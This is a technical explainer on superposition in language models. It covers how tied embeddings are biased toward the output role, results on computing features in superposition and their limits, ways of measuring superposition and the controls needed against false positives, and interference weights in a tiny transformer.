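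In full-size models, tied embeddings seem to be shaped more by their output role than by their input role. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model. After the best linear alignment, the tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output vectors and 0.53 with its input vectors. The two versions were trained on different releases of the data, so tying was not the only difference. The researchers also found that gradients from the output side dominate early in training and that scaling up the input gradients reduces the bias, which is better evidence that the gradient imbalance causes it.

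The bias makes the early layers' work harder. Lopardo and colleagues trained a linear translator with a learned offset to predict the model's final output from the vector at each layer. At the input layer, the translator's predictions still differed from the final output by about 9.2 bits for the tied model and 7.0 for the untied one. Tying also saves many weights in small models, which may be why practice varies with size. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie the matrices, and those with 8 billion or more keep them separate, while OLMo 2 and 3 keep them separate at every size.

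Even with separate matrices, feed-forward layers change what the model learns from each example. In a zero-layer transformer, an occurrence of "Tuesday" as the current token changes only one input vector, the one for "Tuesday". In a model with a feed-forward layer, it also changes weights that every token uses. If g is the loss gradient at the final vector and h(a) lists the neurons' activations for token a, one step of gradient descent on W_out moves the final vector of another token c by

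−η (h(a) · h(c)) g

The more strongly two tokens activate the same neurons, the more a training update for one changes the predictions after the other. An update for "Tuesday" can therefore improve the predictions after "Wednesday", even if "Wednesday" is rare in the training text. This sharing hurts the predictions after "a" and "an" until the neurons distinguish them. A zero-layer transformer also shares some knowledge between tokens through W_U, but it still has to learn each token's input vector separately.

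This does not change the bigram ceiling, but it can lower the loss on new text when training data are limited, because a bigram table that exactly fits the counts for rare tokens also fits their noise.

### Computing more features than there are neurons

To produce the neuron superposition described earlier, a layer has to compute more features than it has neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition.

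The usual test problem is universal AND. The input has m binary features, with only a few active at once, and a single layer has to make the AND of every pair available to a linear readout. In an attention-free transformer, the features could be properties of the current token, such as "starts with a capital letter" and "is a verb". A full transformer has more use for such combinations, because attention can bring in information about an earlier token, such as "Michael", when the current token is "Jordan".

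A simple way for a feed-forward layer to compute the AND of every pair of features is to use one neuron per pair, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both features are active. With 10,000 features, that takes about 50 million neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to use far fewer neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are active. To find the AND of two features, the readout averages all neurons whose subsets contain both.

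Suppose there are 40,000 neurons and each reads a random 5% of the 10,000 features. Any two features then share about 100 neurons. If only those two features are active, all 100 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If only one of them is active, along with an unrelated third feature, about five of the 100 neurons also read the third feature and give a false signal, so the average is about 0.05 instead of 0. More active features would cause more false signals, so the method depends on sparsity.

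For a fixed error and a fixed number of active features, Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m, where m is the total number of features. This result describes growth at very large m. Their proof uses a width proportional to log⁸ m, and when m is 10,000, log⁸ m is about 52 million, more than one neuron per pair of features.

That result assumes that every input feature has its own axis. In a residual stream, the inputs may themselves be in superposition, and reading them then adds interference. Their theorem for this case gives a width of about √m for one layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, though the abstract gives the larger m^(2/3). Errors also build up across layers, so the researchers insert layers between steps to clean up the features. A network of width d can then simulate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5. For d = 768, that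 is about 21,000 features, ignoring logarithmic factors and unknown constants.

A suitable readout can also recover all the ANDs from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. So being able to read "capitalized and a verb" from a layer does not show that training produced it or that the model uses it.

### Limits on computation

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. In the paper's version of the problem, the network computes a chosen list of m′ ANDs, and its inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition.

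The proof works by counting the possible tasks. With 1,000 input features there are 499,500 pairs, so specifying an ordered list of 10,000 of them takes about 189,000 bits. The network's weights must contain this information, because different lists require different weights. In general, the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer with n neurons and n inputs has n² weights, so the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′). The bound also holds for networks that make some errors, though the proof is longer.

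Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For the 3,072 neurons in one of GPT-2 small's layers, that is roughly a million, up to an unknown constant factor. Adler and Shavit also construct an error-free network with about √m′ log m′ neurons, so the bound is nearly tight. Storing m′ sparse features without computing them can take far fewer dimensions, as few as about log m′.

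The universal-AND result, which uses only a power of log m neurons, is consistent with this. Universal AND is a single fixed task for each m, so there is no list to store. The readout selects the pairs, and its weights do not count toward the number of neurons.

Small memorization experiments also suggest that computation is the tighter limit. When a trained feed-forward network had to recover sparse features from a random projection into fewer dimensions, its accuracy depended mainly on the number of neurons and little on the width of the projection.

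These constructions show what a network can compute with suitable weights, but training may produce different weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a trained model of the universal-AND problem, whereas the construction uses sparse random subsets. However, Adler and Shavit report that later experiments found one of their techniques in small trained networks. These networks route the inputs for each output through a particular group of neurons, and the groups overlap.

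### The compressed-computation dispute

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model that seemed to learn computation in superposition. It takes 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1 and has to output x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each, using 50 ReLU neurons. A fixed random matrix embeds the inputs in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose reads the outputs. The residual connection supplies the x_i term, so the neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

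A network without superposition could compute 50 of the functions exactly and ignore the rest. Its average loss per feature, counting only the times a feature is active, would be 0.083. The trained model reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 features about equally, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) gives a different explanation. The 100 embedding directions are random and overlap slightly, so the residual connection also adds a little of every other input to each output. The neurons have to correct this, and their actual target is

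ReLU(x_i) + Σ_j M_ij x_j

where M is the identity minus the table of dot products between the embedding directions. The researchers call M the mixing matrix. A plain one-layer network without the large residual stream, trained on this target, behaved in the same way.

The low loss depended on the mixing term, even though the term ought to make the task harder. When the researchers set M to zero, the network no longer beat the 0.083 baseline. When they made M random and gradually increased its size, the loss at first fell almost in proportion, then rose again once M became large. To test whether the noise from the mixing term only helped training find a good solution, they trained a network with the term and then continued training without it. The loss immediately rose to the baseline or above.

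The learned weights fit this account. The neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions in which M has positive eigenvalues, so they seem to have specialized in the mixing term. Weights that the researchers built from a factorization of M, without any training, also beat the baseline, but by less than the trained network did. The title says "probably" partly because the researchers have not worked out the full mechanism.

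The result counts against this model as an example of computation in superposition, but it does not show that training can never produce one. Squared error may favor computing half the functions well. Later experiments removed the residual connection and used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily. The network then learned all 100 functions about equally well, using an overlapping group of five to seven neurons for each. These groups resemble the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, and the network had no mixing term to exploit. Language models train on cross-entropy, so these results do not show which solution their feed-forward layers would learn.

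## How superposition is measured and what can fool the measures

Most measures of superposition come from toy models with known features. To apply them to a trained embedding, a researcher has to assume that each token is a feature or train a second network to look for features. Either approach can give an untrained matrix of random numbers nearly the same score as a trained one.

In the formulas below, W_i is the vector for token i, either a column of W_E or a row of W_U, and Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1.

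### Overlaps between token vectors

The simplest measure is the average squared dot product over all pairs of rescaled vectors. Computing it requires only the matrix, but with GPT-2 small's dimensions, the average for random vectors is already within 1.5% of the Welch bound, the minimum possible, so training could hardly lower it.

A direction that all tokens share can easily hide a change that small. If every vector has 0.6% of its squared length in one common direction, the average rises by as much as the gap between random and optimal. In the unembedding, this common part raises all logits equally and doesn't affect the probabilities, so it makes sense to subtract the average row before measuring. In the embedding, a common vector does affect predictions, because it adds the same logits after every token, as an output bias would.

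The average also hides clusters. Suppose the tokens form 500 groups of about 100, and half of each token's squared length comes from a vector shared by its group. Two tokens in the same group then overlap by about 0.5, 14 times the typical overlap of random vectors. But only 0.2% of pairs are in the same group, so the root-mean-square overlap rises only from 0.036 to 0.042. A histogram of the overlaps would reveal the groups.

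### Features per dimension

Elhage and colleagues count the features in their toy model with the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of all squared entries of the matrix:

features per dimension = ‖W‖_F² / d, where ‖W‖_F² = Σ_i ‖W_i‖²

*Toy Models of Superposition* estimates how many features a toy model stores by summing the squared lengths of the feature vectors. This works because a stored feature has a vector of length close to 1, and an ignored feature has a vector of length close to 0. The paper applies this measure to networks with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, and plots the number of dimensions per stored feature as the features become sparser. The curve stays near 1 and near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity. At 1/2, the features form pairs of exactly opposite vectors.

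Token vectors in a language model need not have length 1. In an earlier example, the embeddings had length 15 and the output vectors had length 1, so the formula gives 14,700 features per dimension for the embedding matrix and 65 for the unembedding. Dividing W_E by 15 and multiplying W_U by 15 would swap the two results without changing the logits. Liu and colleagues' measure, the number of vectors longer than 1/2, has the same problem outside a toy model.

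Guo and colleagues avoid the dependence on scale with a participation ratio:

r = (Σ_i ‖W_i‖²)² / Σ_i ‖W_i‖⁴

If k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero, r equals k. For both matrices in the example, r is 50,257. It is also very close to 50,257 for an untrained embedding, since random vectors in 768 dimensions all have nearly the same length. In the toy model, a zero vector means that the network has discarded a feature, but when a token's embedding is zero, the model still makes a prediction, assigning equal probability to all next tokens.

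### How much of a dimension each token gets

For a single feature, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

The sum includes feature i itself. If two unit vectors point in opposite directions, each has a squared dot product of 1 with itself and 1 with the other, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, each vector has a squared dot product of 1 with itself, cos² 72° = 0.095 with each of its two neighbors and cos² 144° = 0.655 with each of the other two. These five values add up to 2.5, so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5. Together, the five features use 5 × 2/5 = 2 dimensions, which is the number the plane has. In the toy model, the values of D clustered at fractions like these, including 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra.

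The capacity that Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define looks different:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

Multiplying the top and bottom of D_i by ‖W_i‖² gives C_i, so the two are equal. Scherlis and colleagues add that each feature's capacity lies between 0 and 1, that the capacities sum to at most d, and that rotating or rescaling the whole matrix leaves them unchanged. They call a matrix efficient if the capacities sum to d. In every efficient matrix, the features split into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces, and within each subspace the vectors cover all directions evenly.

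With 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, the average capacity can be at most 0.0153, so most tokens cannot be near 1/2 or 2/5. Random vectors have an average capacity of 0.0151 and a total of about 756, so an untrained embedding is already 98.5% efficient. If a common vector makes up half of every token's squared length, the total drops to about 4. In the unembedding, subtracting that vector would bring the total back to about 756 without changing any prediction.

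Low capacity is also weaker evidence of lost information in a zero-layer transformer than in the toy model. Scherlis and colleagues show that C_i is the squared correlation between a feature and its linear reading, so a C_i of 0.015 suggests that very little of each token survives. In the earlier example with random output vectors, the right token still got 98.3% of the probability. C_i adds up the interference from all tokens as though many could be active together, but the input contains only one at a time, so a token's largest overlap matters more than the sum.

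Comparing capacity across tokens may be more informative than averaging it. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the frequent ones got more room. They measured this with a leverage score:

h_i = Ŵ_iᵀ ( Σ_j Ŵ_j Ŵ_jᵀ )⁻¹ Ŵ_i

For vectors of equal length, h_i is never smaller than D_i, and the h_i of all stored features add up to the number of dimensions. This total is 768 even for a random embedding, but in a random embedding a token's h_i would be unrelated to its frequency. A clear relation would therefore be evidence that training had allocated the space. It would not prove that the tokens are the features, since common tokens could also have more properties worth storing.

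### What singular values can show

The singular values σ_k of a matrix show how much of its variation lies in each of up to d perpendicular directions. Another participation ratio summarizes them:

R = (Σ_k σ_k²)² / Σ_k σ_k⁴

If the variation is spread equally over K directions, R equals K. A low R means that the vectors vary mostly along a few directions.

R can never exceed d, so it cannot show that a model has more features than dimensions. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* when they first tried to count features from the eigenvalues of a matrix recording which features occur together. That matrix has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the layer has neurons, however many features the layer represents.

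R also largely repeats the overlap measure. The sum of σ_k⁴ equals the sum of all the squared dot products between token vectors, so for vectors of length 1,

R = V / ( 1 + (V − 1) μ )

where μ is the mean squared overlap. Random vectors with GPT-2 small's dimensions have R ≈ 756, and the 500 groups have R ≈ 551. If a study reports both low overlaps and a flat spectrum, it has reported one finding twice.

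A flat spectrum is not enough to establish superposition. In the binary code described earlier, with all 65,536 codes in use, R is 16, the highest possible value, and the mean squared overlap is exactly at the Welch bound. By these measures, the tokens share the space perfectly, but there is no superposition if the features are the 16 digits. A steep spectrum doesn't rule out superposition either, because many features could share the few strong directions.

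### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and, for any vector x, predicts how strongly each direction is present:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec z

The entries of z are called latents, and z usually has several times as many dimensions as x. Training minimizes the same kind of objective used for the sparse dictionary described earlier, ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ_i z_i, whose second term keeps most latents at zero. If each vector x is a sum of a few features from a long list, the columns of W_dec can come to match those features.

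Bereska and colleagues turn the latents into a count. They run many inputs through the autoencoder and compute each latent's share of the total activation:

p_i = Σ_s z_i(s) / Σ_j Σ_s z_j(s)

where s runs over the inputs. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing it by the number of dimensions gives the degree of superposition:

F = exp( −Σ_i p_i ln p_i ), ψ = F / d

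Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. With shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, F is about 3.4, because the weaker latents count for less. Bereska and colleagues describe F as the minimum number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference, so ψ above 1 means superposition. They use "minimum" loosely. They note that 1,000 features could have an F of only 50 if most are rarely active, but giving each feature its own perpendicular direction would still take 1,000 dimensions.

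A test of the measure used 100 toy models that each compressed 20 features into five neurons, with sparsities from 0.001 to 0.999. For each model, an autoencoder with 40 latents was trained on 10,000 activations, without access to the true features. The resulting values had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the toy models' weights. The Frobenius measure worked on the toy models' weights but failed on the autoencoders' weights, where it gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4.

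The measure can also indicate that a model has no superposition. On small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, ψ rose to about 1 as the researchers narrowed the model, and then performance collapsed. They attribute this to the tasks, which keep most features active most of the time and so prevent superposition.

Absolute counts are less reliable. In networks with 64 hidden neurons, F leveled off as the dictionary grew when λ was at least 0.1. At λ = 0.01 it kept growing, because the autoencoder split single features into ever finer pieces. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings rather than reading F as a literal count. For one 512-dimensional feed-forward layer of Pythia-70M, their paper gives about 5,600 effective features in one place and 10,000 in another.

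Three further problems come up when the vectors are token embeddings.

F depends on how one samples the tokens, even when the embedding stays the same. Suppose the embedding has 768 dimensions and every token has its own latent, always with the same strength. If each token in the vocabulary appears once in the sample, F is 50,257 and ψ is about 65. If the sample is ordinary text, the shares are the token frequencies, and F is the perplexity of a model that ignores context. That perplexity was 962 for the Wall Street Journal text mentioned earlier, which would make ψ about 1.25.

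F also cannot exceed the number of latents. Bereska and colleagues typically use four latents per dimension, so ψ could be at most 4, even in a model with 65 tokens per dimension.

The obvious remedy, a dictionary with at least one latent per token, creates the third problem, which is that the autoencoder can memorize the token table. If the dictionary directions have length 1, a weighted sum of them can never be longer than the sum of the weights. A token vector of length 1 therefore adds at least 1 to the sparsity term, whichever latents represent it, and a single latent pointing at the token achieves that minimum. Among 50,257 random vectors in 768 dimensions, no two overlap by much more than 0.22, so a bias of −0.3 would keep each latent inactive for every token but its own. F would then wrongly indicate that the tokens are the features of a random matrix.

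### Random transformers and random vectors

The most direct check on a method for finding features is to run it on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of several versions of each model:

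- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with every weight matrix redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding left in place
- a control in which a token got a new random vector each time it appeared

To score the latents, Heap and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each one from text that activated it. The language model then saw passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marks were in the right places. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random was larger in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on one-layer transformers in which such scores did separate trained from random models.

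The random models scored well because each token still had its own fixed vector. Many of their latents were easy to explain because they responded to only one or a few tokens, such as "Stark" wherever it appeared. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. This is a serious concern for attention-free transformers because their residual stream is always a fixed vector per token, so an autoencoder can find clean single-token latents in it even before the transformer is trained.

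Heap and colleagues also asked whether token embeddings are in superposition to begin with. They first made artificial data by adding up sparse features along overlapping directions, and compared it with Gaussian vectors that had the same mean and variance. They trained autoencoders on both with different values of λ and plotted the variance explained at each level of sparsity. The autoencoders explained the same share of the variance with much sparser codes on the artificial data than on the Gaussian vectors.

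They then repeated the comparison with real embeddings. The paper's text lists both GloVe vectors, which are word vectors trained on counts of nearby words, and the embedding matrices of Pythia models, but the published curves cover only GloVe, in 50 to 300 dimensions. The GloVe vectors were easier to encode sparsely than the Gaussian ones, but the gap was smaller than for the artificial data. So these word vectors have some sparse structure, though apparently less than data built to have it.

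Even the smaller gap may overstate the evidence for superposition. The Gaussian vectors matched the mean and variance, but if they did not match the correlations between dimensions, the autoencoder could have gained from those correlations alone. On the other hand, the experiment used a single random seed and one vector per word, so the autoencoder may have missed some features. GloVe is also trained on a different objective from a zero-layer transformer.

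Passing either kind of vector through an untrained two-layer MLP made it easier to encode sparsely. An attention-free model with feed-forward layers therefore needs a control with random feed-forward weights as well as random embeddings.

### Three controls and what each can rule out

Applying the same random rotation to all token vectors leaves every length, overlap, capacity and singular value unchanged. A score that does change, such as kurtosis, depends on the individual axes and does not measure superposition. The rotation does not change an autoencoder's objective either, so retraining one on rotated vectors shows how much its results vary by chance.

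In an untied zero-layer transformer, stretching the embeddings can change their overlaps without changing any logit, as long as the unembedding is rescaled to compensate. For example, multiplying the second coordinate of the embeddings (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) by 10 lowers their cosine from 0.98 to 0. An overlap therefore means little unless it is computed from a version of the vectors that does not depend on such a stretch.

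**Shuffled tokens.** Randomly reassigning the vectors to tokens tests claims about meaning. If a latent seems to stand for animals, or close neighbors seem to share a part of speech, the same scoring method should do much worse after the shuffle. This can't test whether a model uses superposition, because it leaves the geometry unchanged. A stronger version is to shuffle the training text and train a new model on it. This preserves how often each token occurs but destroys the information about which tokens follow which, so any remaining geometry must come from token frequency or the training procedure.

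The matched-covariance control draws Gaussian vectors with the same mean and full covariance matrix as the real ones. Their singular values and average overlap are nearly identical to those of the real vectors, but they have no clusters or sparse features. A Gaussian copy of the 500 groups would have the same root-mean-square overlap of 0.042, but its largest overlaps would be below 0.3, and the peak at 0.5 would be gone. If a measure gives the real vectors and the copy the same score, the score reflects only the spectrum.

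### A procedure for a zero-layer transformer

This procedure is meant to distinguish three accounts of the features in a trained zero-layer transformer: each token is a feature, the features are a few properties that tokens share, or each token combines shared properties with a component unique to it. No published study seems to have run the whole procedure, so the outcomes below are predictions.

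1. **Fix the geometry.** Subtract each current token's average logit from its column of W_U W_E, then take the singular value decomposition. Give current token a the vector whose k-th entry is σ_k times the entry for a in q_k. Distances between these vectors are exactly the distances between the tokens' centered logits, so they don't depend on how the model divides the work between W_E and W_U. Subtract the average vector, and leave out tokens too rare to have moved far from their starting values.

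2. **Change the width.** Train models with, say, 256, 512, 768 and 1,024 dimensions, each from two random starts. If a few hundred properties were all that mattered, the additional singular values would be close to zero beyond that width, and the loss would stop falling. If both keep changing, the few-properties account is probably wrong, at least over that range of widths.

3. **Compare the overlaps with a matched-covariance copy.** A clear excess of large overlaps counts against the account on which tokens are the only features. To find out what the overlapping tokens have in common, use labels that do not come from the model, such as part of speech or capitalization, and repeat with shuffled labels.

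4. **Test a dictionary on tokens it has not seen.** Train sparse autoencoders of several sizes, all with far fewer latents than tokens, on 80% of the vocabulary, and measure how well they reconstruct the other 20%. Memorizing a token is no help here. If a few shared properties are enough, a dictionary with fewer than 768 latents should reconstruct the unseen tokens almost completely. If each token is its own feature, the dictionary should do no better than one trained on the matched-covariance copy. For a mixture, it should beat the copy but level off well short of a full reconstruction, with larger dictionaries improving only on the tokens they were trained on.

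5. **Check whether the remainder is real.** Whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct could be token-specific knowledge, or it could be noise. Convert the remainder back into logits and compare the two random starts. Knowledge such as "Obama" following "Barack" should appear in both. Leftovers from the starting values, and errors that come from how the tokens happened to be packed, should mostly differ. A reproducible remainder supports a mixture if step 4 found shared structure, and the tokens-as-features account if it didn't.

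The copy in step 4 is essential because a large dictionary can partly reconstruct any vector. For a random vector in 768 dimensions, the 32 best matches among 3,072 random directions explain roughly a quarter of the variance.

Some cases would remain undecided. If each token combined hundreds of properties from a list of several thousand, its vector would look almost Gaussian, and 50,000 tokens might be too few for an autoencoder to recover the list. Each token would then wrongly appear to be its own feature. The number of shared properties would also be uncertain, because a larger dictionary may split "animal" into "pet" and "farm animal", and the reconstruction error does not show which level is right.

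For the binary code, the procedure would find the 16 digits, and the result would indicate a few shared properties without superposition. But no measurement can settle whether meaningless digits count as features.

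## Interference between tokens: weights that the bottleneck forces on the model

Each entry of a zero-layer transformer's table W_U W_E is a virtual weight, meaning that it connects two tokens but is not stored as a separate number. With 4,096 tokens and 256 dimensions, the table has 16.8 million virtual weights, all computed from 2.1 million parameters. Training can give some of them useful values, and those values determine the rest. A virtual weight that does not improve the predictions, or makes them worse, is an interference weight.

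### Why a narrow model has accidental weights

If 256 next tokens have linearly independent output vectors, their logits after "IN" determine the embedding of "IN", and therefore the logits of the other 3,840 tokens. Training cannot set all 4,096 logits independently, so it can only trade them off against each other.

The side effects also have a minimum size. Suppose each token has its own successor, the weight to that successor is 1, and every other weight should ideally be 0. By the same reasoning as for the Welch bound, the squared entries of a table of rank d must add up to at least V²/d. The V successor weights account for V of that total, which leaves an average of at least V/d − 1 per current token for the unwanted weights. With 16 tokens per dimension, the squares of a token's unwanted weights add up to at least 15 on average, compared with 1 for the wanted weight. At that minimum,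 each unwanted weight is still small, typically about 0.06, because each token has 4,095 of them.

In real text, useful weights vary in size, and the small ones can be hard to distinguish from accidental weights. If a token's accidental weights follow a normal distribution around zero, the largest of 4,095 is about 3.6 standard deviations above zero. A useful weight of two standard deviations would be smaller than roughly 90 of the accidental ones.

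### Weight superposition

A note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes the same problem for any two layers whose features overlap. Suppose an ideal network has a weight W*_ij from input feature j to output feature i. A narrower network gives the input features unit directions x_j and the output features unit directions y_i, and stores all the weights in one small matrix:

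W = Σ_ij W*_ij y_i x_jᵀ

Reading the weight from input feature l to output feature k then gives

y_kᵀ W x_l = Σ_ij W*_ij (y_k · y_i)(x_j · x_l)

Each ideal weight leaks into every other in proportion to the product of two overlaps, one between their input features and one between their output features. If both overlaps are 0.1, 1% of one weight leaks into the other. If the two weights share an input feature, the input overlap is 1, so 10% leaks when the output overlap is still 0.1. Olah called this weight superposition.

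The leaks can also be useful. If "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" have similar embeddings and both should raise the logit of "morning", each one's weight adds to the other's. Prieto and colleagues later found similar helpful interference between features. So weights shouldn't be classed as interference just because they are affected by an overlap between two tokens.

### Two networks that agree only on the useful weights

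Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, looked for interference weights in the toy network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compresses a list of features and rebuilds it. Each feature should connect only to itself, so they knew in advance which virtual weights were useful. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, 100 weights connect a feature to itself and 9,900 connect different features. Ideally those 9,900 would be zero, but if every feature's weight to itself is 1, their typical size must be at least 0.2.

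The researchers trained two such networks from different random seeds and plotted each weight's value in one network against its value in the other. The weights from features to themselves were clearly positive in both networks. The other weights were unrelated, so a large one in the first network was no more likely than any other to be large in the second. The researchers had stopped training early because the results at that point looked more like those from a real language model. With longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights formed more regular patterns but still did not match.

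This comparison would be easy to run on two zero-layer transformers, since the tokens have the same labels in both, but it could misclassify some weights. When Olah and colleagues tried other settings, they sometimes got two networks that represented very different sets of weights, so a useful weight may appear in only one of them.

Olah and colleagues give two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between an observed weight and its ideal value. The second depends on how removing the weight changes the loss. If a useful weight should be 1 but the bottleneck has reduced it to 0.7, it contains −0.3 of interference by the first definition. By the second, it is a real weight, because removing it would make the predictions worse.

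Finding the ideal weights is usually the hard part. One could turn every virtual weight into a free parameter and continue training, but Olah and colleagues warn that this might change the features or add connections that the narrow network never represented. In a zero-layer transformer, the ideal weights are known to be the bigram log-probabilities. But the log-probability of a pair that never occurs is minus infinity, so the first definition would give that pair infinite interference, however little it affects the loss. The second definition avoids this problem.

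### When size does not separate them

Researchers can't always filter out interference by ignoring small weights, because interference weights can be as large as some useful ones. An earlier one-layer language model at Anthropic had a feature that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The feature's weights to unrelated tokens overlapped in size with its weights to base64 tokens.

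To reproduce the overlap, Olah and colleagues built a harder toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions. The network had to approximate ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse random matrix and v a constant, using separate matrices to compress and expand. The features formed eight blocks, and A connected features only within a block. With a tenth of the entries in each block nonzero, about 200 of the 16,384 virtual weights should be real. In the trained network, the real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size. However, the researchers had trouble finding settings that produced this overlap, and with the settings they chose, it did not last when they trained the network to convergence.

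They also trained a network on two groups of 100 features that were never active together. The weights between the groups varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because even a large weight between two features does no harm if they never occur together.

Removing each weight in turn and measuring the loss takes too much compute for large models, so Olah and colleagues compared scores that take less compute, such as a weight's size, its average effect on its target and how often it has any effect. They found it more promising to judge a score by how much of the total benefit to the loss came from the weights it picked out than by how many real weights it picked out, because some real weights matter much more than others.

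### A one-layer model with 331 million virtual weights

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies the loss-based definition to a trained transformer with 4,096 tokens, 256 dimensions and one layer, without normalization or biases. The model is not attention-free, since its layer has four attention heads as well as an MLP with 1,024 neurons. Its direct path, W_U W_E, has the form of a zero-layer transformer, but training adjusted those matrices together with the attention heads and the MLP, so the direct path only has to predict well in combination with them.

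MLP neurons are often polysemantic, so Turner, Wu and Batson replaced them with the 4,096 features of a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. They then multiplied the model's matrices to get the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. They added the transcoder's errors back without scoring them.

| Virtual weights | Number |
|---|---|
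| Current token or position to logits | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position to MLP features | 21.0 million |
| MLP features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Attended token or position to logits | 83.9 million |
| Attended token or position to MLP features | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, for attention scores | 104.9 million |

The model has 2.9 million parameters and 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times as many. Because the model has no normalization, these weights and the transcoder's error term together reproduce its output exactly. The token-to-token part of the direct path accounts for 16.8 million of the weights in the table's first row, and position embeddings account for the other 4.2 million.

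### "IN" followed by "utions"

When the model reads the start of the neurotransmitter name ACETYLCHOLINE, it correctly predicts that "E" comes after "IN". The direct path, including the position embedding, adds the most to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" still has the highest total score because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

Leaving position aside, the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Turner, Wu and Batson see no reason why the weight would be large if training could set each virtual weight directly.

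Such an error can survive training because the gradient barely corrects it. For a pair that never occurs, the gradient that lowers its logit is proportional to the probability that the model gives it. The other paths keep "utions" very unlikely after "IN", so this gradient is almost zero. Lowering the weight would also mean changing the vector for "IN" or "utions", which would shift thousands of other weights.

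This error would increase the loss much more in a zero-layer transformer, because no other path could counteract it. The token with the largest weight from "IN" would also be the model's top prediction after "IN", so the gradient would be large and training would probably correct the error. In a trained zero-layer transformer, interference should therefore mostly affect the ranking of unlikely tokens, where errors add little to the loss.

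### Scoring a weight by what it does

Turner, Wu and Batson score each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. They estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w to the logit of token j, the estimate is

effectiveness = ½ w² E[ s² p_j (1 − p_j) ]

Here, s is the strength of the source, p_j is the probability the model gives to token j, and E is the average over the text. For a weight from the current token, s is 1 when that token is present and 0 otherwise.

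Suppose a token makes up 0.1% of the text. A weight of 3 from this token to a next token with a 10% probability has an effectiveness of about 0.0004 nats. A weight of 4 to a next token with a 0.001% probability has an effectiveness of about 0.00000008 nats, roughly 5,000 times less, even though the weight is larger. The formula is accurate only for small changes, and in the first case the exact divergence is about half the estimate.

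A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when one removes it, so harmful weights have negative values. For weights to logits, there is an exact formula:

helpfulness = E[ ln( 1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw)) ) + s w 1(j = t) ]

where 1(j = t) is 1 if j is the token that actually comes next and 0 otherwise. If j never follows the source token, the second term is always zero. A positive weight is then always harmful, like the one from "IN" to "utions", and a negative weight is always helpful.

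In a zero-layer transformer that exactly matched the bigram table, no weight could be harmful, because any change to the best possible predictions raises the loss. Harmful weights exist only where the probabilities are wrong, which could be due to the bottleneck or to incomplete training. The tiny model's loss was still falling when training stopped after a single pass through about 98 million tokens, so some of its harmful weights may be left over from random initialization and would have been removed by more training. Training a wider version for the same number of steps would help separate the two causes.

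### What the scores pick out

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The two most effective go to "T" and "E", and the other leading ones also go to plausible upper-case continuations.

A weight's raw size is sometimes a good guide to whether it helps. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights, which all help, go to the Chinese full stop and the byte tokens that begin Chinese characters. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest raw weights go to Arabic-script tokens. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead moves those tokens down the list, although some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

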